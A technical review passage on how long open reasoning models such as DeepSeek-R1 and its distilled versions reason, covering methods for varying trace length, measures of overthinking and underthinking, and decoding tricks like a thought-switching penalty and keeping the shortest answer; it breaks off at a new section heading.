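# Reasoning length, overthinking and safety in open reasoning models

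## DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning traces and the ways to vary their length

Unlike an ordinary language model, which starts its answer almost at once, a reasoning model is trained to first write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace. In the trace, it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes goes back to try another. A marker ends the trace, and a short final answer follows. Traces often run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write text. Generating each token takes computation, so researchers measure a model's test-time compute, the computation it uses while answering, by counting the tokens in the trace.

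OpenAI introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose consistently as it spent more time reasoning. That result led researchers to study whether more reasoning keeps helping, and whether it also makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably or report its reasons more faithfully. Outsiders could not test much of this on o1, because OpenAI hid the reasoning traces and showed users only a model-written summary. The company wanted to monitor the raw traces without training them to look acceptable, and it also cited competitive advantage.

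The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, under the permissive MIT licence and allowed anyone to train other models on R1's outputs (DeepSeek, 2025). In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe R1 as the first highly capable reasoning model to expose its reasoning. Their paper gave its name to a small field of research on what R1 writes before it answers.

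### How DeepSeek trained R1 and its smaller copies

DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model of 671 billion parameters that had only learned to continue text, and applied reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic, and a rule-based checker rewarded attempts with the right answer in the right format. Although length was not directly rewarded, traces grew steadily longer during training, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. This first model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek fine-tuned the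 base model on a few thousand traces that were easier to read and ran reinforcement learning again. It then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

R1's tendency to reason at length is thus a by-product of rewarding correct answers to checkable problems. There is no particular reason to expect long reasoning to suit trivial questions or dangerous requests, and DeepSeek reported excessive reasoning on simple questions.

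Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller "distilled" models, which it fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1, applying no reinforcement learning of its own. Four build on Alibaba's Qwen (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two on Meta's Llama (8 and 70 billion). The smallest solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems and the 32-billion Qwen model 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. Much of the research on "R1" uses the distilled models because they run on far less hardware. But they learned long reasoning by imitating R1, which developed it largely through reinforcement learning, so a finding about a 7-billion distilled model may not hold for R1.

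### What open traces make possible

Unlike with o1, researchers can read and alter the whole reasoning trace of R1 or a distilled model. They can shorten it by stopping the model partway and inserting the closing marker, which forces an answer from the reasoning so far. They can extend it by deleting the closing marker and having the model continue. They can also write the trace's opening words themselves.

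Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, found that three distilled models wrote much longer traces when they opened with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First". They then took existing traces, changed the first word, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and had the model continue. On grade-school mathematics problems, replacing a long-trace opening with "To" cut the remaining reasoning of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. Because the weights are open, they could also look for the cause inside the model, which would be impossible with a model known only through summaries. They blocked its attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, from reaching the first word at a small share of positions. This closed between 51% and 96% of the gap in length between "Okay" and "First" traces.

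### Four ways of varying length

The oldest method uses the natural variation in a model's traces. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same question produces traces of different lengths, and a researcher can draw many answers, sort them by length and compare accuracy. Marjanović and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, sorted each problem's answers into five length groups, and argued from the results that R1 has a best length for each problem. The model produces every trace unaided, but the researcher doesn't assign the lengths. Whatever made a trace long may also have made its answer wrong, so the correlation between length and accuracy can't by itself show that the extra reasoning did any harm.

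Budget forcing lets researchers set the length of a trace directly. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *s1*. To shorten a trace, they inserted the closing marker once the trace reached a set number of tokens. To lengthen one, they suppressed the closing marker and added the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", recounts after "Wait" is added, and arrives at three. Budget forcing raised the AIME score of their model, s1-32B, from 50% to 57%, though that is only two more correct answers out of 30.

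The recipe's two halves, cutting reasoning short and extending it with "Wait", test different things. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, cut the outputs of four models, two of which had never trained on long reasoning, and accuracy rose with the permitted length in all four. This is nearly inevitable, because a low limit stops the model early on every problem that needs more reasoning. The results show how far reasoning can be shortened before accuracy suffers, but not whether reasoning past the natural stopping point would help. Only adding "Wait" tests that, and it does so with text the model would not have written. When Wu added "Wait" and prompted the model again with everything it had written, the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen gave the same answer as before in 98.9% of cases. This might mean that more reasoning is useless, or just that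 "Wait" is a poor way of getting any.

A researcher can also ask for a length in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues tried token limits, step limits, and general requests to think briefly or at length. The token limit kept s1-32B within its budget in only 40% of runs, against 100% for budget forcing. Given a step limit, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, so the total length hardly changed. R1 does no better at keeping to token budgets in the prompt, according to Marjanović and colleagues. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tried a prompt-based budget on QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, and its AIME outputs shrank only from 8,979 tokens to 8,734. Prompting is worth studying because any user can do it, but it is a weak way to test the effects of length, because the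 length often doesn't change and an instruction to be brief may also change the model's approach.

The last method changes token probabilities during generation. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which determines the token's chance of being chosen. Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check" until the model almost never used them. QwQ-32B's output on the 2025 AIME fell from 15,240 tokens to 10,548, while accuracy stayed about the same (66.7% before, 68.0% after). *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) applies a milder, fixed penalty to 50 hesitation words. The same penalty on random words had a negligible effect, so the result depends on which words are penalized.

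But suppressing words like "check" and "alternatively" removes verification and changes of course as well as tokens, so if accuracy changes, the method cannot show whether shorter reasoning or the loss of those steps caused it. Acting only on the marker that closes the reasoning would be cleaner in principle, but in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), multiplying that marker's score by 2 made the final answers of the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen much longer, and multiplying it by 0.8 easily led to garbled output.

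### Hard problems draw long answers

Problem difficulty confounds comparisons of R1's answers by length, because R1 reasons longer on harder problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, on a set of 2024 competition problems, the model used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the most difficult. Harder problems also lead to more wrong answers, so length can look harmful even when it has no effect.

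Suppose a model answers two problems 100 times each. It gets the easy one right 90% of the time and the hard one 30% of the time, regardless of trace length. Most of its traces are short on the easy problem and long on the hard one.

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 72 right of 80 (90%) | 18 right of 20 (90%) |
| Hard problem | 6 right of 20 (30%) | 24 right of 80 (30%) |
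| Both together | 78 right of 100 (78%) | 42 right of 100 (42%) |

Length has no effect in either of the single-problem rows. The fall of 36 percentage points in the bottom row comes entirely from the mix of problems in each column. A researcher who saw only that row might recommend cutting the model's reasoning short, but this would not improve accuracy.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) pools R1's answers to 500 competition problems and divides them into tenths, from shortest to longest. Accuracy peaks at 93.3% in the third and fourth tenths and falls to 44.4% in the longest. Some of that drop must be due to which problems ended up in the longest tenth, but how much can't be determined from the pooled figures.

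Comparing answers to the same problem, as Marjanović and colleagues did, controls for differences in difficulty between problems but not for differences between attempts. In a hypothetical third problem, half of 100 attempts begin with a sound approach and half with a bad one. Sound starts succeed 80% of the time, whatever their length, and 40 of the 50 finish quickly. Bad starts succeed 20% of the time, whatever their length, and 40 of the 50 run long while the model tries to recover. Short traces are then right in 34 cases of 50 and long ones in 16 of 50. Length still has no effect on accuracy here, because the opening determines both how long the trace tends to run and how likely the answer is to be right.

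There is good reason to think that an early mistake can make an answer longer. *Re²* (2026) draws 128 answers per problem and finds that longer answers to the same problem are more often wrong. Its reading of individual cases traces the longer answers mostly to a serious early mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected the same after examining one AIME question, where the shorter answer used the right method immediately and the longer one backtracked repeatedly.

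Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, also tried to remove this second layer. They sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired short and long answers to the same question that followed the same plan, as judged by another language model. The long answer in each pair was at least 50% longer. In one small Qwen3 model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 across unpaired answers. With the plan held fixed, the association fell to about zero, and across 13 independently trained reasoning models the longer answers were right 0.5 percentage points less often. However, extra reasoning may help precisely when a model drops a bad plan for a better one, and pairs that share a plan exclude those cases.

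*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) normalises reasoning length within each question and finds that it matters mostly on questions the model solves some of the time. Questions that a model always or never solves give no information about the effect of length, so a benchmark full of them will make length look unimportant.

### An early generation of models

R1 was released nearly two years ago, so experiments on it describe the first generation of open reasoning models and need checking against later ones. There is some reason to expect the results to carry over. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) credits R1 with establishing the combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that became the dominant recipe. Marjanović and colleagues also repeated some of their tests on two later open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.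 Both seemed to have a best reasoning length, as R1 does, although gpt-oss reasoned in a very different pattern.

Results from R1 do not always hold for other reasoning models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model scores 84.4% even on the longest tenth of its answers, only a few points below its peak, so accuracy does not always collapse in the longest answers as it does with R1. Wang and Reid found that longer answers from the distilled R1 models were right 1.9 points more often with the plan held fixed. Models that other groups built from the same base, teacher and recipe showed no such gain, so the benefit seems specific to DeepSeek's weights. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested the "Wait" method on a small Qwen3.5 model trained under a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens. Adding the word made the model use more tokens but did not restore the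 gains that longer reasoning normally gives.

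## Easy problems solved several times over

R1 reasons at length even on simple questions. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, measured how much of that reasoning is useful. They popularised the word "overthinking" for reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. The first version of the paper appeared in December 2024, just before R1's release, so the R1 figures come from a 2025 revision. The final version was published in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

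### Counting solutions

They defined a "solution" as a stretch of output that contains an explicit answer, and used Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model from Meta, to split each output into solutions. They tested R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on three sets of mathematics problems of rising difficulty. ASDIV has 2,305 elementary-school word problems, GSM8K has 1,319 word problems that a middle-school pupil should be able to solve, and MATH500 has 500 problems from high-school competitions.

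R1 averaged 4.5 solutions per problem on ASDIV, the easiest set, and 4.3 on MATH500, the hardest. QwQ averaged 3.5 and 3.2. These gaps are small, but R1's is wider within MATH500, which grades its problems from level 1 to level 5. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions at levels 1 and 2 and 3.9 at levels 4 and 5, even though its outputs got longer as the problems got harder. This may be partly because models often switch approach on hard problems before reaching any answer, and an unfinished attempt does not count as a solution here.

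When either model reached the right answer, its first solution already contained it more than 92% of the time. That first solution generally took up less than 60% of the output. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of its output.

### Outcome efficiency and process efficiency

Chen and colleagues turned these observations into two measures. Outcome efficiency is the share of an output that the model needed to reach its first right answer, averaged over all N problems:

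$$\xi_O = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_1\frac{\hat{T}_1}{T_1} + \sigma_2\frac{\hat{T}_2}{T_2} + \dots + \sigma_N\frac{\hat{T}_N}{T_N}\right)$$

T_i is the total number of tokens in the output for problem i, and T̂_i is the number up to the first correct answer. σ_i is 1 if at least one solution in the output is correct and 0 otherwise.

QwQ produced 13 solutions in 901 tokens when asked to add 2 and 3. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens, so the outcome efficiency, the share of tokens used to reach the first correct answer, was 39/901, or 4.3%.

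Solving a sum several times might still be worth something if the methods differ. Process efficiency therefore credits every solution that brings in a new method, right or wrong:

$$\xi_P = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{D_1}{T_1} + \frac{D_2}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{D_N}{T_N}\right), \qquad D_i = \sum_{m=1}^{M_i}\tau_i^m\,T_i^m$$

Here M_i is the number of solutions in output i and T_i^m is the length of the m-th solution. The factor τ_i^m is 1 if the solution's method has not yet appeared in that output and 0 if it has. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the solutions by method and put QwQ's 13 into seven groups. Solution 1 states the fact, Solution 2 breaks the sum into smaller steps and Solution 3 counts objects. Solution 4 counts objects again and Solution 5 returns to the smaller steps. Later solutions check by subtraction, set up an equation, convert the numbers into binary and Roman numerals, and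 consider modular arithmetic. The seven solutions that introduced a new method took 39, 109, 39, 29, 29, 19 and 59 tokens, for a total of 323 out of 901 and a process efficiency of 35.8%.

R1's averages are much less extreme than this example:

| Test set | Accuracy | Solutions | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
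| GSM8K | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| MATH500 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

About half of a typical R1 output thus came after the first right answer, and about a third repeated a method. Llama-3.3-70B, which solves each problem once, offers a rough comparison, since the two models differ in more than their reasoning. On ASDIV, Llama scored 95.6% with 166 tokens per problem, while R1 scored 1.5 points higher with five times as many tokens. On MATH500, R1 again used about five times as many tokens but scored 21 points higher than Llama's 75.4%.

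Outcome efficiency penalizes only the text after the first right answer, so an output that meanders for 5,000 tokens, reaches the answer and stops scores 100%. Because σ_i is 1 if any solution was right, an output that found the right answer and then dropped it gets the same credit as one that found it and repeated it. The metric therefore measures surplus text but doesn't show whether that text did harm.

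### Training the repetition away

Chen and colleagues then tried to shorten QwQ's responses by training it on its own outputs. They sampled ten outputs for each training problem, discarded the wrong ones, and built pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. They cut the preferred output off after its second correct solution, which left one check in place. The rejected output was the longest sample. They trained on these pairs with SimPO, a method that makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text.

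The paper reports a 48.6% reduction in tokens on MATH500, but in its results table QwQ's average falls from 2,407.9 tokens to 1,330.7, a reduction of 44.7%. The 48.6% figure matches ASDIV, where the average fell from 741.8 to 381.6. Accuracy fell only slightly on MATH500, from 93.0% to 92.8%, and on ASDIV, from 96.9% to 96.8%. It rose on GSM8K, from 94.8% to 96.0%.

The results on harder tests are less certain. The trained model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, down from 46.7% before training, but that is a difference of one problem out of 30 and could easily be chance. Keeping the check also seems to matter. Keeping only the first correct solution reduced the average on MATH500 further, to 1,016 tokens, but accuracy fell to 91.0%.

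Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, retested the idea on the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, fine-tuning it directly on shortened outputs instead of on pairs. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.9% on a letter-counting task that had also supplied training examples. On the 2024 AIME, it fell from 63.3% to 50.0%, or four fewer problems solved. The sample is still small, but the direction matches QwQ's result.

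### Redundant is not the same as useless

In the remaining cases, up to 8% of those the model ever got right, the first solution was wrong and a later one was right, so the 92% figure does not prove that nearly everything after the first solution is waste. For a model that scores 96.4%, these later solutions could add as much as seven points of accuracy. The model also cannot identify the wrong first answers in advance, so it cannot check only those.

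Whether checking raises accuracy depends on how often the first answer is right, how often a check repairs a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. *REIN* (2026) reports these rates for a system trained to reflect on a draft before delivering it. Reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). If those rates were fixed, checking would raise accuracy when the first answer was right less than about 92% of the time, and lower it above that. The rates surely vary, since a right answer to an easy sum is hard to spoil. Still, the arithmetic shows how checking can raise accuracy on competition problems but leave it unchanged, or lower it slightly, on elementary-school ones.

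Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much eight open reasoning models gained by continuing after their first candidate answer. The models included two distilled R1 models and R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. The researchers collected 3,427 outputs per model on five mathematics sets and had a language model mark every point where a candidate answer appeared. Human checkers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. More than 90% of the later passes left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Its share was larger on the easier sets, where the models had the least to gain.

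Repeated solutions were also useful as training data. Kang and colleagues took long traces from R1 and Qwen3-8B that reached the right answer more than six times, made six versions by cutting them after the first through sixth candidate answers, and fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version. Each version had 28 million tokens, so those with more repetition covered fewer problems. Models trained on six-answer traces still beat those trained on one-answer traces by 4.05 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later correction for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suspect that models learn more from seeing several routes to an answer than from seeing one. If so, developers who remove repetition from a model's outputs before training on them may lose a benefit that efficiency scores don't measure.

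### When the surplus spoils an easy task

Sorting a list is simple, but extra reasoning can make the result worse. In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) gave seven models lists of 2 to 256 numbers or words and asked for only the sorted list. The score combines whether the output is a valid list, whether it is in the right order, and whether it contains the same items as the input. The "DeepSeek-r1" he tested was the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, not R1 itself. It came last with 0.524, while Llama-3.1, a non-reasoning model of the same size, scored 0.704.

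The distilled model put items in order almost as well as Llama, scoring 0.887 to Llama's 0.915. It fell behind mostly on validity, where it scored 0.638 to Llama's 0.843. Herbold read some of the traces while investigating the failures and found three recurring patterns. In some, the model compared words letter by letter for so long that it ended up explaining how sorting works instead of returning the list. In others, it looked for an equation that would generate the numbers, or copied out the whole list repeatedly and risked losing items each time.

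The outputs he could not parse had by far the longest traces on average. This correlation has the same weakness as the pooled comparisons in the previous section, because longer lists produce both longer traces and more mistakes. His reading of the traces is better evidence that the reasoning itself led the model off the task, though he chose them from failures. Reasoning does not always hurt here, since OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini came first with 0.977. However, it often converted number words such as "three" to integers and sorted them by value when the task called for alphabetical order.

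### Why the model keeps going

Dang and colleagues proposed that this repetition starts with a rough guess, which the model forms as soon as it reads the question. If careful reasoning then leads to a different answer, they suggest, the conflict triggers more rounds of checking. For example, when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", R1 tends to say 2 if it answers immediately. When it reasons, it reaches 3 but keeps rechecking that answer.

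To observe the guess, they closed the trace before any reasoning and forced an immediate answer, 64 times per question. They then split the questions in half by how much these guesses conflicted with the model's eventual answer. R1's outputs were longer in the high-conflict half, by 32.1% on letter counting in Chinese, 42.1% on logic puzzles and 23.6% on the 2024 AIME. Difficulty could produce the same pattern, since guesses are worse on harder questions, so they also measured how long the models took to reach a first answer. Within each task, that length was nearly the same regardless of conflict.

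They also tried two interventions on the 14-billion distilled Qwen. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer, so it continued from its own reasoning alone. The text after the first answer shrank by 31% to 54%. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the harder sets, from 36.7% to 46.7% on the 2025 AIME, mostly because the model got stuck in endless loops less often. But deleting the question removes not only the guess but also what the model would check its answer against, so the model would check less even if the guess played no part.

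In the other, cleaner intervention, the model was fine-tuned on short statements that gave either a right or a wrong answer to particular letter-counting questions, then asked those questions. Compared with training on unrelated statements, training on wrong answers lengthened the average output from 355.5 tokens to 454.9, and training on right answers shortened it from 600.8 to 412.1. This is good evidence that a wrong early belief prolongs reasoning, at least on one simple task.

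It can't be the full explanation, though. For 2 plus 3, any immediate guess would presumably be 5, which is also the answer the reasoning gives, yet QwQ still produced 13 solutions. Dang and colleagues found some reflection even when guess and reasoning agreed, and attributed it to routine checking. Their account therefore explains the extra repetition on questions that mislead the model, but not the basic habit of rechecking. That habit plausibly comes from the training described earlier, in which another check could earn a reward and was never penalized.

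### Whether newer open models still do it

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models on easy and hard questions. The easy part has 1,327 questions across 72 subjects, plus 133 of the simplest MATH problems. They generated the 1,327 questions with the language model Llama-4-Maverick and kept only those it answered correctly in all eight attempts without long reasoning. A typical question is how long a one-metre rod is in centimetres.

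Their score for the easy part counts a right answer at every token limit above the length of its reasoning, and averages over limits from 0 to 1,000. A right answer after T tokens of reasoning therefore earns 1 − T/1,000, and nothing if it took more than 1,000. These are some of the open models, with the average tokens they spent on reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
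| Distilled R1, Llama 8B | 1,307 | 93.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 98.1% | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,632 | 98.3% | 14.6 |
| Magistral-Small | 3,303 | 95.7% | 6.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 467 | 97.1% | 72.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 154 | 97.1% | 83.3 |

Most open models released after R1 were no better in this respect, and Magistral, from the French company Mistral, was far worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were the exception. Reasoning length also depended on superficial features of the question. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the Qwen3 models' traces by about 42 tokens.

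Aggarwal and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and found little evidence that reasoning made answers to easy questions significantly worse. Harmful overthinking, in which further reasoning replaces a right answer with a wrong one, was rare on these questions. In one trace, the model correctly named Ariana Grande as the singer of "Thank U, Next", went back and forth, and settled on Lady Gaga. Reasoning also had little room to improve accuracy, because the filter kept only questions that an ordinary model already got right.

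Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning models repeat themselves in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*. They first compared 14 open models from the Qwen3 and distilled R1 families on simple questions, and found that reasoning made outputs five to twenty times longer. The benefit depended on the task. Reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 97.4% to 100% on first-grade ASDIV problems and from 74.8% to 91.5% on GSM8K, so it can still help with some school mathematics.

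Zhang and colleagues then split the traces of four larger models into steps that each propose an answer, and labelled how each step related to the one before. The 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 and two mid-sized Qwen3 models moved fairly directly towards the right answer, then verified it repeatedly. Qwen3-235B kept exploring alternatives, sometimes abandoning a right answer it already had. On a set of date calculations, stopping this model after its eighth step gave 63.3% accuracy, against 52.9% for its full traces. They chose that stopping point using results on the same questions, which biases the 63.3% upward.

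The most detailed measurement so far also relies on stopping with hindsight. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) took 16 traces per question from six open models, cut each trace at many points and sampled 16 answers from every cut. For each trace they found the earliest point at which accuracy was highest. On MATH500, 78.8% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, yet running to the end lowered accuracy by only 1.83 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 61.4% came after it, but accuracy fell by 16.98 points. How much a model repeats itself is therefore a poor guide to how much the repetition hurts accuracy. The measured losses are probably somewhat too large, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. They also cannot be negative, because the comparison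 is always with the best point on the curve.

All six models date from 2025, so the measurement does not cover this year's releases. The six differ widely. On MATH500, the share of tokens after the best point was 79% to 85% for three distilled R1 models and 92.0% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but 45.4% for gpt-oss-20b. A model can evidently reason at length on hard problems without re-solving easy ones as many times.

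## Correct approaches abandoned on hard problems

On a hard problem, R1 and similar models may find an approach that would work, drop it for another before finishing, and end with a wrong answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. The name can mislead, because underthinking usually makes an answer longer, as each new approach adds text even if the model takes none of them far enough.

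### Switching approach in wrong answers

Wang and colleagues collected answers from R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on three hard sets: the level 5 problems in MATH500, 198 GPQA questions, and the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. They divided each answer into "thoughts", stretches of text that follow one approach. To find where thoughts began, they read some of QwQ's answers and listed phrases that tend to signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find such phrases in every answer and classify each one as a real change of approach, which started a new thought, or a habitual use of the phrase, which did not.

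On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more changes of approach. Two ordinary models wrote right and wrong answers of similar length. Difficulty confounds the comparison of switches, as it does comparisons of length, because R1 and QwQ switch more on harder problems.

Wang and colleagues recognised that a model that keeps switching approaches is underthinking only if it abandons good ideas. It may instead have no good ideas and be working through a series of bad ones.

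### Judging the abandoned thoughts

Two distilled R1 models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, judged whether each thought in the wrong answers was correct. Each judge was given the problem, the thought and the correct answer, with instructions to check the thought, continue from it to the correct answer if possible, and rate its confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave it a 2.

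Wang and colleagues tested this method on the last thought in each of QwQ's answers to 90 AIME problems, which they could label by whether the final answer was right. The judges correctly classified 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 incorrect ones. The method found at least one correct thought in over 70% of the wrong answers, often among the first few thoughts.

That 70% is probably too high. A judge that knows the answer can work backwards from it, and a thought that does little more than restate the problem may pass because it is consistent with the answer. The check can't rule this out, because a last thought normally ends in an answer and the abandoned thoughts are unfinished.

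Even a judge that really was 82% accurate on unfinished thoughts would accept about 18% of the bad ones. If its errors were independent, an answer with seven bad thoughts would have a 75% chance (1 − 0.818⁷) of containing at least one that the judge wrongly accepted. Errors on the same problem are surely related, which lowers that chance, but the answers with the most switches still give the judge the most opportunities to mistake a bad thought for a correct one.

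### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues then measured how much of a wrong answer comes after its first correct thought. For N wrong answers, the underthinking score is

$$\xi_{UT} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\left(1-\frac{\hat{T}_1}{T_1}\right) + \dots + \left(1-\frac{\hat{T}_N}{T_N}\right)\right]$$

T_i is the number of tokens in wrong answer i, and T̂_i is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If the answer has no correct thought, T̂_i equals T_i and the answer contributes 0, on the assumption that the model never understood the problem.

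In the paper's example, QwQ is given a problem whose equations resemble those of two ellipses. It makes a sound start by noticing this in its first thought, which ends after 411 tokens. It then goes through 24 more thoughts and finishes with a guess after 7,681 tokens in total. The score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 94.6%.

The score resembles the outcome efficiency that Chen and colleagues defined for easy problems, but it applies to wrong answers and counts the text after the first promising idea instead of the text before the first right answer. It also depends heavily on the judges, because a long answer scores close to 100% if they wrongly accept an early thought in it. Better models also have fewer wrong answers to average. R1 scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME, against 65.0% for QwQ, but R1 got only eight of the 30 problems wrong in that run. On the level 5 MATH500 problems, R1 scored higher than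 QwQ, 65.4% to 58.2%.

### Penalising the switch

If models leave good ideas too early, making it harder to leave should help. Wang and colleagues tried this with a thought-switching penalty, which needs no training. It lowers the scores of switching words, but only near the start of each thought. If z_v is the usual score of token v, the penalised score z′_v is

$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v - \alpha s_v & \text{while } k < \beta \\ z_v & \text{once } k \ge \beta\end{cases}$$

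Here s_v is 1 for tokens that signal a switch and 0 for all others, and k is the number of tokens the model has written since the current thought began. For the first β tokens of a thought, the method subtracts α from the score of each switching token. After that the model can switch freely, but each switch starts a new thought and the penalty applies again.

They tried a grid of settings with QwQ on the 2022 and 2023 AIME and kept the best, α = 3 and β = 600. Subtracting 3 from a token's score divides the odds of choosing it by about 20. A switching word with a 50% chance of coming next falls to about 5%, but one with a 95% chance still appears nearly half the time, so the model can abandon an approach when a switch was already very likely.

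They then drew 32 answers to each test problem with and without the penalty:

| Model and test set | Accuracy | Switching words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ, 2024 AIME | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| QwQ, GPQA | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ, level 5 MATH500 | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| Distilled R1, Qwen 32B, 2024 AIME | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| R1, 2024 AIME | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

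Accuracy rose in every row, but larger cuts in switching came with smaller gains. If premature switching caused many of the errors, they should have come with larger ones. QwQ gained most on the AIME, where its switching words fell by only 14%. R1's switching words fell by 59%, but its accuracy rose by one point, or about ten more right answers out of 960, which could easily be chance. When a prompt told R1 to finish every idea, it scored 72.4%, slightly worse than with no prompt.

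The fall in the underthinking score is also weaker evidence than it looks. With the penalty, QwQ's average score on the AIME fell from 40.6% to 35.8%, but Wang and colleagues averaged over all 32 answers and counted right answers as 0, so the average drops whenever the model gets more answers right. Dividing the average by the share of wrong answers gives the score among wrong answers alone. That score was about 66% without the penalty and 64% with it, so the remaining wrong answers showed nearly as much apparent underthinking as before.

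R1's gain may be small because R1 rarely loses a problem by abandoning a good idea. Alternatively, R1 may often lose problems this way, but the penalty also kept it on bad ideas it should have left, which roughly cancelled the benefit.

### Keeping the shortest answer

Wang and colleagues got a much larger gain for R1 from a rule that leaves the reasoning alone. Raoof and Dimakis had noticed that the wrong answers of reasoning models tend to be longer, and proposed running the model several times and keeping the answer with the fewest tokens. They called this Laconic Decoding. Wang and colleagues compared it on the 2024 AIME with the usual way of combining several answers, a majority vote:

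| Model | One answer | Majority of 16 | Shortest of 4 | Shortest of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 38.3% | 44.6% | 47.0% | 45.1% |
| Distilled R1, Qwen 32B | 61.4% | 68.9% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| R1 | 73.8% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 83.2% |

Keeping the shortest of four answers raised R1's score by more than seven points, and keeping the shortest of 16 raised it by more than nine, but this requires running the model four or 16 times. Adding the switching penalty made little further difference to R1 (83.3% with 16 answers).

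This rule works because shorter answers to a given problem are more often right, whatever the reason. It would work even in the earlier hypothetical problem, where a sound start made answers both short and correct and length itself had no effect. The gain therefore gives no reason to think that cutting R1's reasoning short would improve its answers.

Later studies support the link between shorter answers and correctness, but not always the practice of choosing the shortest answer. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that reasoning models' correct answers are shorter than their incorrect answers to the same question, with no stable difference in ordinary models. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, tested ways of choosing among several answers on the 2024 AIME. Choosing the shortest answer beat choosing the longest for most models, but a majority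 vote generally did best.

### Holding on only to promising ideas

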